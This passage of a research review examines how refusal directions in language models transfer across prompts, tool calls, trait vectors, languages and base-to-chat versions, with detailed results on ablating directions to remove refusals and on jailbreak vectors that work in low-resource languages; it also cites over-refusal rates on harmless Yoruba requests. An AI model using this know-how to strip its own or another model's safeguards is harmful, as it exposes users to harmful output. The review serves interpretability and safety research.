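When a direction works, it works best on other safety refusals. The second WildGuardMix direction eliminated 95.7% of Gemma's refusals in the safety and content-policy categories, but only 25.0% in the other four. The gap was smaller in Qwen (92.4% against 75.7%) and Llama (64.5% against 53.3%). In all three models, some refusals of incomplete or impossible requests appear to depend on something that a safety direction doesn't capture. This matters little to an attacker, who gains nothing when a model stops asking for missing information.

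The study offers limited support for the idea that each harm category has its own refusal mechanism. The directions differ, but a single well-chosen direction can remove most refusals across all the safety categories.

### Features found one prompt at a time

In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about transfer. They worked mainly with Gemma-2 2B and 265 harmful prompts from 14 categories. For each prompt, rather than averaging over many requests, they looked for the words most closely tied to its harmful content and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features active on those words. They then amplified small groups of these features while the model answered the same prompt. A judge model scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

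Das and colleagues steered answers by amplifying features, and 17.4% of about 10,300 steered answers scored as more harmful than the unsteered answer to the same prompt. When they amplified the same features on harmless rewrites of the prompts, the share was 6.0%. They describe the features as largely specific to the prompt.

Their comparison can't show that, though. A harmless rewrite gives the model much less opportunity to produce something harmful, so we would expect a lower figure even if the features affected refusal on every prompt. Testing this would require amplifying the features found in one harmful prompt while the model answers a different harmful prompt.

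Some of the effective features had no obvious connection to harm. One group that worked on a prompt about financial crime consisted of features for weather forecasts, graphics code and mathematical symbols. These features may affect refusal in some hidden way, or amplifying them may just disrupt the model. Das and colleagues compared their method with an attack that adds a short string to the prompt, but that comparison can't separate the two explanations. Amplifying randomly chosen features would have been a better control.

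### From chat replies to tool calls

Many models can now call tools, which are functions that do things such as place a trade or retrieve a medical record. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether refusal learned in chat carries over to these actions. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appeared as an ordinary chat message, as a message to a model with tools, and as a more pressuring message to a model with tools. Fixed rules flagged forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or bypassing an approval step.

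The five models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful chat requests. Gupta and colleagues then looked only at the requests that a model had refused in chat. With tools available, and without the extra pressure, between 10% and 52% of those requests led to a forbidden action. Qwen3 14B had the highest rate and Cohere's Command R 7B the lowest. Command R's rate was low partly because it called tools for only 11% of harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions of the requests are also worded differently from the chat versions, because they name the tools, so the availability of tools may not account for the whole gap.

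Gupta and colleagues computed a refusal direction from the chat prompts and measured how far the models' activations extended along it. This value was lower in four of the five models when tools were available. In all five, a lower value predicted an unsafe tool call, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A direction derived from chat therefore still carries information about refusal when the model is choosing an action.

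Controlling the action was harder. Gupta and colleagues set the activation's component along the direction to its value in the matching chat request. This prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, and less than half for most models. When it prevented an unsafe call, the model usually made no call rather than a safer one. Adding enough of the direction to stop nearly all unsafe calls also stopped legitimate tool use or damaged the output.

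Gupta and colleagues also removed the direction while the models answered ordinary chat requests. Refusal of harmful requests fell in Command R and, to a lesser extent, in Mistral and Llama, but it rose in Qwen and Gemma. The rise may only mean that the directions chosen for those two models were poor, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that removing one direction switches off refusal. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where the harmful and harmless averages were furthest apart. Arditi and colleagues chose their direction by its effect on refusal and checked that removing it barely changed answers to harmless requests. Of the five directions in the tool study, only Command R's passed that check. This part of the experiment measured refusal in text, so it is weak evidence about tool calls.

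### Ordinary vectors that weaken refusal

A steering vector can weaken refusal even if nobody designed it to. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination on six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers built the vectors from pairs of multiple-choice answers that nobody had tampered with to make the vectors dangerous. They then applied the vectors while the models responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, none of which had been used to build the vectors.

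In Qwen 14B, the "Self-Awareness" vector alone raised the success rate of these requests from 4% to 42%, and combining it with a simple jailbreak template raised the rate to 80%. The rise to 42% was unusually large, since steering without a template typically changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a template, changes above 30 points were common for some traits, and the largest increase across all the tests was 57 points. Some vectors made the models safer, reducing the success rate by up to 50 points. A trait's name did not reliably predict its effect. For example, steering towards coordinating with other AI systems reduced the success rate.

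The vector's angle to the refusal direction predicted its effect much better. Vectors that pointed partly against the refusal direction raised attack success, and vectors that pointed partly along it lowered it. The closest test of this relationship used a template that tells the model to begin its reply with a set sentence. In five of the six models, cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in the vectors' effect on attack success, but in the smallest model, Qwen 3B, it explained only 2%.

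This need not conflict with Nadaf's finding that the cosine similarity between two vectors is a poor predictor of whether one can replace the other, because the two studies use the cosine to measure different things. Nadaf compared pairs of vectors for the same ordinary task, without knowing which part of either vector mattered. In the safety study, one of the two vectors is already known to control refusal, so the cosine estimates how far the other pushes the model along that direction.

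The researchers also removed each trait vector's component along the refusal direction and applied what was left. This consistently reduced the vector's effect on attack success, which suggests that much of that effect comes from its overlap with the refusal direction.

Many different vectors can weaken refusal, so a vector that works on new harmful requests needn't be the refusal direction or closely resemble it. A modest component along that direction, with the right sign, may be enough, particularly if the prompt also pushes the model to comply. Still, the effects of these vectors mostly follow from their overlap with that one direction, as one would expect if it were central to refusal.

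Overlap with the refusal direction can't easily explain all of the transfer. A random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to that direction, yet two of the four models that Ball and colleagues tested each answered 19% of harmful requests when they added one. Their results table doesn't include a rate for the unsteered models on the same requests, so the models may have given some of those answers without any steering. The rest would be due to the disturbance caused by adding a vector, whatever its direction.

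## Transfer across languages

Nearly all the experiments so far used English prompts. Removing a refusal direction derived from English requests also makes models answer harmful requests in nearly every other language that researchers have tried. A direction derived from another language works about as well if the model usually refuses harmful requests in that language, and usually much less well if it doesn't.

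### How often models refuse without steering

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the main test in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They used Google Translate to translate Arditi and colleagues' English requests into 13 other languages, including German, Chinese, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. The resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, covers seven writing systems and has the same 572 harmful test requests in each language.

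WildGuard, an open-source moderation model, classified each reply as a refusal or as compliance. Because it works best in English, the researchers first translated non-English replies into English. This table gives some of the compliance rates before steering, in percent.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
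| Qwen-2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Of the 14 languages, they class only Yoruba as misaligned. The label depends on the model as well as the language, and they apply it loosely. They highlight compliance rates above 10% as a sign of vulnerability, but they count German, Chinese and Thai as safety-aligned even though Qwen's compliance rate is above 10% in all three.

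### Removing a direction from another language

Wang and colleagues found the English direction mostly by following the 2024 method. They then ablated that direction while models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families answered harmful requests in the other languages.

Ablation substantially raised compliance across the languages, regardless of script. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma already complied with 57% of the requests, the rate rose to 87%. This is a normalised effect of 0.70, or 70% of the maximum possible increase.

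Ablating the English direction in Llama cut refusal of harmful English requests from 99% to 2%, while the score on a standard knowledge test barely moved (68.5 to 68.0). Ablating two other harmful-minus-harmless differences, taken from other places in the same model, left refusal at 100% and 55%. These controls are stricter than random directions, and many steering studies leave them out, but the researchers ran them only in English.

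Wang and colleagues derived directions from German, Chinese and Thai requests and tested them in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Ablating any one of the three directions raised compliance to nearly 90% or more in all the safety-aligned languages. In Gemma, it also raised compliance in Yoruba from about 58% to over 90%. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. The Yoruba direction transferred poorly to most languages, though somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba.

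The way the researchers filtered requests may help explain the Yoruba result. Before averaging, they discarded any harmful request that the model wasn't inclined to refuse, based on the probability that its reply would begin with a typical refusal word in that language. In a language where the model answers most harmful requests, few are likely to pass this filter, leaving fewer examples of refusal from which to compute a direction.

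Other kinds of steering vector may transfer across languages less easily. In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) trained vectors that shift a model's activations for another language towards those for English, which improved its answers on reasoning and knowledge tests. These vectors transferred better between languages that the model represents more similarly. The evidence is thin, with only six pairs of languages, but the result makes sense because the vectors capture the difference between one language and English, which varies by language, whereas a refusal direction captures the difference between two kinds of request within a language.

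### Adding the direction back

In the reverse test, Wang and colleagues added the English, German or Thai direction as the models responded to harmful requests. Compliance fell to nearly zero in most languages, and in Gemma the English direction cut it to 0% in most of them. Yoruba was again the exception, with Gemma's compliance falling only from 58% to 28%.

The paper concludes that it is hard to induce or remove refusal in a language where safety alignment doesn't exist. That is too strong for Gemma, where the English direction could raise or lower compliance in Yoruba by about 30 points. However, it could not raise refusal in Yoruba to the level of the other languages.

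### Why a shared direction doesn't give equal protection

Llama complies with 2% of harmful requests in English and 29% in Korean, even though one direction appears to control refusal in all these languages. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests along that direction.

Refusal directions computed in different languages are nearly parallel. Ablating the English direction therefore also removes most of the corresponding signal in German or Thai, which is why the attack transfers. But even when the directions are parallel, harmful and harmless requests can overlap more in some languages than in others. In English they form two distinct clusters, while in other languages the clusters are closer together relative to their spread, so more harmful requests fall between them and fail to trigger refusal.

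*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) supports the first part of this account in a different type of model, a multilingual mixture-of-experts model tested in English and five Indian languages. The harmfulness directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages, and 0.95 among the Indian languages. These values are very high, but using translations of the same requests in every language probably inflates them. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) provides a weaker hint from a model that fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. It reports that directions derived from Chinese and English prompts are most effective in closely matching parts of the model.

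To measure separation, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each request, let *a* be the average distance from its activation to others in its own group, and *b* the average distance to those in the other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the researchers average it over all requests. If harmful requests are typically 2 units from one another and 4 units from the harmless ones, they score (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.5. A score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

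In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English but only 0.22 for German, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.24 for Thai. English also scored highest in Qwen and Gemma, though in Gemma it was only slightly ahead of German (0.31 against 0.29).

Yoruba doesn't fit the explanation. Its silhouette score in Llama was 0.32, better than German's, even though Llama complies with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The researchers suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that still isn't well separated from the harmless ones. If so, we can't use the silhouette score to predict how safe a model will be in a given language.

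A further experiment gives better evidence that position between the clusters matters. For each of six languages, Wang and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between harmful requests the model had complied with and those it had refused. Adding this difference to the activations for refused requests made Llama comply with 21% to 100% of them, depending on the language, and Qwen and Gemma with 20% to 38%. Subtracting it from the activations for requests the model had complied with cut compliance to 25% or less.

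### Recognising harm without refusing

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that the model often recognises harmful requests in some languages but still doesn't refuse them, whereas poor separation suggests that it struggles to recognise them. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped these by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as a rough guide to how much training text each language has. Across the same three models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9% in the best-covered group, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the worst-covered group.

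Aziz and colleagues computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten best-covered languages and measured how far each request's activation extended along it. Harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones in the poorly covered languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them, including those where the model rarely refused. However, harmful requests scored lower in the worst-covered languages than in the others.

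A model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones and still refuse neither. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model refuses any request that scores above 6 along the direction. In English, harmless requests score 0 to 2 and harmful ones 8 to 10, so the model refuses every harmful request. In a poorly covered language, harmless requests also score 0 to 2, but harmful ones score only 3 to 5. A classifier with a cut-off of 2.5 would separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but the model would answer every request because none scores above 6.

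If this is the problem, pushing activations further along the direction should bring refusal back, and it often did. In Qwen, the poorly covered languages needed a larger push than the others to reach their highest refusal rate. But a lower score can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also built a defence that added the direction whenever a classifier flagged a request as harmful. With Qwen, the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful Amharic requests, but 52% of all the harmful Amharic requests were flagged, received the added direction and still weren't refused.

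For the worst-covered languages, the original explanation may be closer to the truth. *Minionese* trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from activations, in 18 languages and three models. In most languages the probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.85. In Yoruba and Zulu they fell almost to chance in the models' later layers. Aziz and colleagues got better results for Yoruba, but they read the activations at a single middle layer, so both findings can be right.

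Several independent directions can control refusal in English, but they may not all transfer to other languages. In *Minionese*, the researchers fitted five directions to each model's activations. Only the main one separated harmful from harmless requests well outside English, and it hardly separated them in the worst-covered languages. The other four had average separations near zero or negative. A jailbreak vector built from one of those four might therefore work in English and fail elsewhere, though the researchers measured only activations and did not steer the models with these directions.

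### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba is the only language in PolyRefuse that clearly has little data, so the Yoruba results might have been specific to that language. Ivanova's replication adds three languages: Belarusian, which is close to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia; and Tajik, which is close to Persian. On a scale of language resources from 0 to 5, English is in class 5, Thai and Belarusian are in class 3, Yoruba is in class 2, and Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1.

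Ivanova used one model, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5. She derived a direction from each of four languages and ablated it while the model answered harmful requests in all four. The table gives the percentage of requests the model complied with.

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
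| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The columns for Bashkir and Tajik requests are easy to misread, because the model already complied with about nine in ten of them. The normalised effect corrects for this. For the English direction on Bashkir requests, it is

(0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.098 / 0.121 = 0.81

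The English direction cut refusals from about 69 to about 13 of the 572 requests, while the Belarusian direction removed only about nine. The Belarusian direction's normalised effect is therefore only 0.13, even though its non-refusal rate of 89.5% is close to the English direction's 97.7%.

The model complies with a quarter of harmful Belarusian requests before any steering, well above the 10% mark. A steering vector derived from Belarusian still raises compliance in English from 5% to 93%, so a language evidently doesn't need to be fully safety-aligned to yield a direction that works in other languages.

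The Bashkir and Tajik directions gave compliance of only 0.06 and 0.33 on English requests. Ablating them didn't raise compliance in their own languages either. Tajik compliance stayed at 92%, and Bashkir compliance fell from 88% to 72%, a normalised effect of −1.30. The English direction was thus much better at removing Bashkir refusals than the Bashkir direction. The model's few Bashkir refusals seem to depend on much the same direction as its English refusals, but the recipe couldn't find that direction using Bashkir requests.

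In Ivanova's experiments, the Tajik direction raised compliance with Belarusian requests from 25% to 72%, a normalised effect of 0.63, and had a modest effect on English requests. These results don't quite support her conclusion that the directions from Bashkir and Tajik fail to change refusal reliably in any language. Without a random or unrelated direction for comparison, we can't tell how much of these effects came from a refusal signal and how much from disturbing the activations.

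The geometry also differed from that in the earlier study. Only the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with the English one, and the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to it. The alignment varied by layer, with the Bashkir signal aligning best with English in later layers and the Tajik signal in earlier ones. The silhouette scores were 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian and below 0.1 for Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. Unlike in Llama, Yoruba fits the expected pattern here.

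When Ivanova added the English direction instead, compliance fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. In Bashkir and Tajik, as for Yoruba in Gemma, the direction had a large effect but didn't restore the protection that English speakers get.

### How universal is "universal"?

Transfer across languages could mean that one good direction works on requests in every language, or that a good direction can be extracted from any language. Strong evidence supports the first claim. The English direction worked across the PolyRefuse languages in several model families, and in the replication it closed at least 81% of the remaining gap in all four languages. The second claim does not hold in general, because the directions extracted from Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik were all poor.

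The title of the original study limits its claim to safety-aligned languages, and within that limit the claim holds up well. The limit is important because the method needs refusals to find a refusal direction. Unsurprisingly, it succeeds only in languages where the model refuses fairly often. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

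The replication covers only one model and three new languages, too few to settle where the boundary lies. Results might well differ in Gemma. In the worst-covered group tested by Aziz and colleagues, Gemma refused 70% of harmful requests and the smaller Qwen model only 29%, so the recipe would have many more refusals to use in Gemma. For now, the model's refusal rate in a language seems a better predictor than the language's family or script of whether that language will yield a good direction.

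### Translated requests and translated replies

Both studies of transfer rely on machine translation, which is least reliable for the languages where the results are most interesting. A mistranslated request may no longer be harmful or may make no sense, so the model's reply to it is weak evidence of how safe the model is.

Researchers usually check translated requests by translating them back into English and comparing their meaning with the originals. On one automatic similarity scale, where 100 is a perfect match, Wang and colleagues got 91 for Dutch and 72 for Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues note that a good score on their version of this check doesn't show that the translation sounds natural or that the request is equally harmful in another culture. Ivanova reviewed her translations by hand, using her fluent Russian and some background in Turkish and Persian, but she isn't a native speaker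 of any of the three languages. She is least confident about Bashkir, the language with the most negative result.

Some evidence suggests that the transfer isn't just a product of machine translation. Aziz and colleagues also tested harmful requests that native speakers had written or edited in five varieties of Indonesian and related languages. The three models refused only 6% to 16% of them. Adding the direction from the ten well-covered languages, none of which is Indonesian, raised the refusal rate to between 62% and 93%.

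Judging the replies is also difficult. Wang and colleagues used WildGuard on replies translated into English, while Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The two studies share three models and the PolyRefuse requests, but they sometimes report very different compliance rates without steering. For Gemma in Yoruba, Wang and colleagues found 57% compliance and Aziz and colleagues found 33%. For Llama in Korean, the rates were 29% and 50%. Differences in how the researchers generated the replies may explain some of this, but gaps of about 20 points are a reason for caution about rates in languages that the judges handle less well.

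Aziz and colleagues compared 600 of their judge's decisions in the six worst-covered languages with human labels and found 92.5% agreement. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge's label was "refusal" and the human's was "answer". The human annotators were also given machine translations, so this isn't a fully independent check. Detectors that haven't been trained on a language can do much worse. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, out of 100) below 70 for an existing multilingual refusal detector that didn't cover African languages, and above 90 for a detector trained on them.

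As in the English experiments, some compliant replies were harmless. After Wang and colleagues ablated the English direction, they asked Gemma in Korean for a campaign shaming overweight people, and it designed one encouraging them to feel good about their bodies. In Ivanova's replication, ablating the English direction raised Belarusian compliance to over 99%, but the attack success rate to only 91%.

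Translation errors and a biased judge could shift a rate by 10 or 20 points, but they can't plausibly explain the main finding, a jump from 5% to 93%. They matter much more for Bashkir and Tajik, where the whole argument depends on a few dozen refusals.

### Speakers of poorly covered languages

An attacker can therefore use a jailbreak vector derived from English to get harmful answers in other languages, such as Thai. The replication suggests that this vector will probably work better than one derived from a language in which the model seldom refuses.

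In the worst-covered languages, an attacker may not need a vector. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tests whether four models refuse 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. In Somali, Llama-3.1 8B refused 7% of the prompts, and Gemma-2 9B, the best of the four, refused 60%. Both refused every prompt in English, so testing them only in English would miss this weakness.

The people who speak these languages are therefore more exposed to harmful answers, which Ivanova rightly calls a fairness problem. They may also get less help with ordinary requests. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, the smaller Qwen model refused harmless requests in Yoruba almost as often as harmful ones (39.8% compared with 43.5%).

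Aziz and colleagues used a shared direction as a defence, adding it when a classifier judged a request harmful and ablating it otherwise. With only 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language, average refusal of harmful requests in the six worst-covered languages rose from 44% to 67%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 10% to 13%. The 67% is still about 20 points below the unsteered models' rate in well-covered languages. Without the target-language examples, the defence helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse, so even this partial remedy depends on collecting data in each language.

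## Transfer between a base model and its chat version

A base model and the chat model made from it share most of their internal workings, but the base model usually answers harmful requests and the chat model usually refuses them. The chat model's refusal direction works in the base model, but the base model's direction usually has little effect in the chat model. An attacker would want transfer from base to chat, because the base model already refuses far less.

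### Why no map is needed

Developers make a chat model by training a copy of the base model further. The two models' activations have the same length, and each position keeps roughly the same role because the extra training changes the weights far less than pre-training did. A steering vector from either model can therefore be added directly to the other's activations. Models that start from different random weights lack this correspondence, even if they share an architecture and a training set.

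In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether representations of facts transfer between Llama and Mistral base models and their chat versions. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one of its activations with the matching activation from a true statement about Paris. If the model then judged the false statement true, that activation must have carried the relevant fact. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, but activations from the chat model often failed in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old representations of facts and add new ones.

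*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used feature dictionaries trained on a base Gemma model's activations to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, and training the dictionaries further on chat data raised this to 0.98. So features learned before any refusal training can describe most of the refusal direction, though this doesn't show that the base model uses them to refuse.

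### The chat model's direction in the base model

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues examined whether refusal training creates the refusal direction or repurposes one already in the base model. They took the refusal directions of four chat models and measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the corresponding base model's activations. Harmful and harmless requests gave clearly different values, so the direction already separated the two in the base models. But they did not steer the base models, so the result does not show whether the direction affects the base models' behavior.

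Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) steered base models in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*. They studied Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, each paired with its chat version. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. The base models' refusals are at odds with the usual account that base models don't refuse because nobody has trained them to.

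Adding a refusal direction, from either the base or the chat model, made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests, but it also made them refuse harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the direction removed nearly all of the base models' refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training in these two families mostly strengthens a refusal mechanism the base model already has.

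Refusals were counted by matching stock phrases, so some were probably missed. The paper also reports no comparison with a random direction, which makes the results from adding the vector less certain than those from ablating it.

### Where base models learn to refuse

These refusals may come from the pre-training text. Qwen-1.5 and Gemma-2 were released after ChatGPT, so their training data may contain ChatGPT refusals copied from the web. Developers may also have filtered the data or added synthetic text, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that this blurs the line between a base model and a chat model.

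Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 because its developers collected its web text before ChatGPT's release. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, but bluntly and briefly, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction made LLaMA 1 refuse more. The direction computed from LLaMA 1 itself often produced what the researchers call "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't do it.

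Ablating the refusal direction failed in the LLaMA 1 base model. In Vicuna, its chat version, ablation worked with Vicuna's own direction but not with the base model's. For this family, chat training seems to have changed how the model refuses rather than strengthening the base model's existing mechanism. However, LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the request, so the difference may have nothing to do with Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations.

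A base model's refusal rate also depends heavily on the text around the request. Kissane and colleagues later found that Pythia 12B, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests. When they added Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them. A base model predicts how a document continues, and in a transcript of a polite assistant, a refusal is a likely continuation. The refusals may therefore reflect the character the prompt describes more than any fixed policy of the model.

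### The base model's direction in the chat model

Du and colleagues tested the opposite transfer. They computed a refusal direction from each model using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then applied the base model's direction to the chat model. Their three model pairs were Llama-3.1 8B and two that Kissane and colleagues had also studied, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen-1.5 0.5B. They too counted stock refusal phrases, in responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

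The table gives refusal rates in percent. The last column is the retention ratio, calculated here from their results.

| Chat model and test | No steering | Native direction | Base direction | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, ablation on harmful requests | 98 | 1 | 95 | 3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, ablation on harmful requests | 98 | 0 | 87 | 11% |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B, ablation on harmful requests | 85 | 4 | 13 | 89% |
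| Llama-3.1 8B, addition on harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Gemma-2 9B, addition on harmless requests | 2 | 75 | 9 | 10% |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B, addition on harmless requests | 3 | 68 | 27 | 37% |

In Llama and Gemma, the base model's refusal direction was nearly useless in the chat version. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction has "limited forward transferability".

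Their summary doesn't fit the Qwen result well. They write that neither the Qwen nor the Gemma base direction can successfully steer the chat model, yet ablating the Qwen base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%. Someone could have jailbroken that model with the base direction and lost little effectiveness. Adding the direction had a weaker effect, but that test used harmless requests, so it is less relevant to jailbreaking.

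Results were also mixed for a second Llama model. It had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, while adding its native direction made it refuse 100%. Ablating the base direction did not change how often it refused harmful requests, but ablating its native direction only reduced refusals from 99% to 79%, so there was little effect to transfer.

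Du and colleagues suggest that supervised training leaves a model prone to refusing and that later preference training, which rewards preferred replies over rejected ones, reduces this tendency. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the supervised model is a separate fine-tune of the same base model, trained on different data, and not an earlier stage of Meta's chat model.

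### Truthfulness transfers much better

Du and colleagues ran a similar test on truthfulness. They computed each model's truthfulness direction as the difference between its mean activations on true and false statements. In the Llama family, these directions had high cosine similarity across the base and post-trained models, but they describe the similarity between the base model's refusal direction and those of the post-trained models as "very low".

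They computed the truthfulness direction from five sets of statements, on subjects such as cities and inventors, and tested it as a probe on a sixth. On the Llama chat model's activations, the base model's probe was always within 4 percentage points of the chat model's own. They also steered the chat model, adding the direction to flip its answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE" or subtracting it to do the reverse, and scored the change with a version of the normalised effect. The scores for the base model's direction and the chat model's own differed by at most 0.04. When told that Paris is in China, the chat model answered "TRUE" with a probability of 0.94 with either direction added.

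This is good evidence that vectors can transfer from a base model to its chat version without a map. It is weaker evidence that refusal is special, because the truthfulness and refusal comparisons were not equally fair. For truthfulness, Du and colleagues took activations from every Llama model at the same layer and token position, and they describe only one prompt format. For refusal, they used different prompt formats for the base and chat models in the Llama and Gemma families, and they took the three Llama directions from three different token positions.

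Zhao and colleagues' Llama-2 results show how much token position can matter, so some of the low similarity between the Llama directions may come from the position at which Du and colleagues measured them rather than from post-training.

Ablation transferred only in Qwen, which is also the only family whose base model was prompted with the chat format unchanged. With three models, this could be a coincidence. The transfer could also be explained by Qwen being by far the smallest model, or by chat-style text that may have been in its pre-training data.

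### A representation that the base model doesn't use

The two groups' results are easier to reconcile if we separate representing harmfulness from refusing because of it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's tendency to refuse depends on a position p along one direction and on how strongly later layers respond to it, a number g:

refusal signal = g × p

and that the model refuses when the signal is above 5. Harmful requests sit at p = 8 in both versions. The base model has g = 0.4, which gives a signal of 3.2, so it answers. The chat model has g = 1, which gives 8, so it refuses. Adding 7 units along the direction in the base model raises the signal to 0.4 × 15 = 6, and it refuses too. Training has changed only the strength of the link, but that is enough to change the behaviour.

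This would explain both findings. The result in Arditi and colleagues' appendix requires only that the base models represent the difference, while Kissane and colleagues' steering result also requires a weak link from that difference to refusal.

If g were 0, steering along the direction would never change the base model's behaviour, but a vector from the base model could still work in the trained one. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a case much like this outside refusal. They studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". Backtracking is common in reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering.

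Ward and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, with Llama-3.1 8B, the base model it came from. The reasoning model wrote out solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the backtracking in them. The researchers then ran both models on these texts and computed a steering vector from each, using activations from shortly before the backtracking began. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

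The vector from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The effect in the reasoning model was much larger than that of random noise or of vectors for other reasoning steps, although noise also made the model write "Wait" more often. The base model's vector didn't directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that the reasoning model learned to act on.

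The evidence covers only one pair of models, and the direction is often active when no backtracking occurs. Ward and colleagues present the result as an existence proof and think the direction is one of several signals behind backtracking.

Tool use gives a second, weaker parallel. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that a 270-million-parameter base model had more features tied to specific tools than its instruction-tuned version, but steering the base model was ineffective.

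### Why the base direction might still fail

A stronger link alone can't explain why the base direction fails in Llama and Gemma. If the base and chat versions used the same direction and differed only in the strength of the link, g, a vector from either version should work in the chat model, as it does for backtracking.

One explanation is that the recipe finds the refusal direction less accurately in the base model. Suppose both versions share one refusal axis, and the computed direction has a cosine of 0.9 with it in the chat model but only 0.3 in the base model. Ablating the chat direction would then remove 81% of the signal in either model, while ablating the base direction would remove only 9%. If the remaining parts of the two vectors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The vectors would therefore have low similarity and transfer well from chat to base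 but poorly from base to chat, even if post-training had not moved the axis.

If this is right, the base direction should also work badly in the base model, and in Llama it did. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, and ablating its own direction only lowered that to 17%. With so few refusals, it is hard to tell which candidate direction best suppresses them. The recipe had a similar problem in Bashkir and Tajik.

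The explanation looks less convincing for Gemma. Kissane and colleagues almost completely ablated refusal in the base version, and since their method applied the base and chat directions separately, ablating the base model's own direction probably worked. If so, chat training may have given Gemma an additional refusal mechanism that ablating the base direction doesn't remove. The same may be true of Vicuna, which kept refusing after ablation of the LLaMA 1 base direction.

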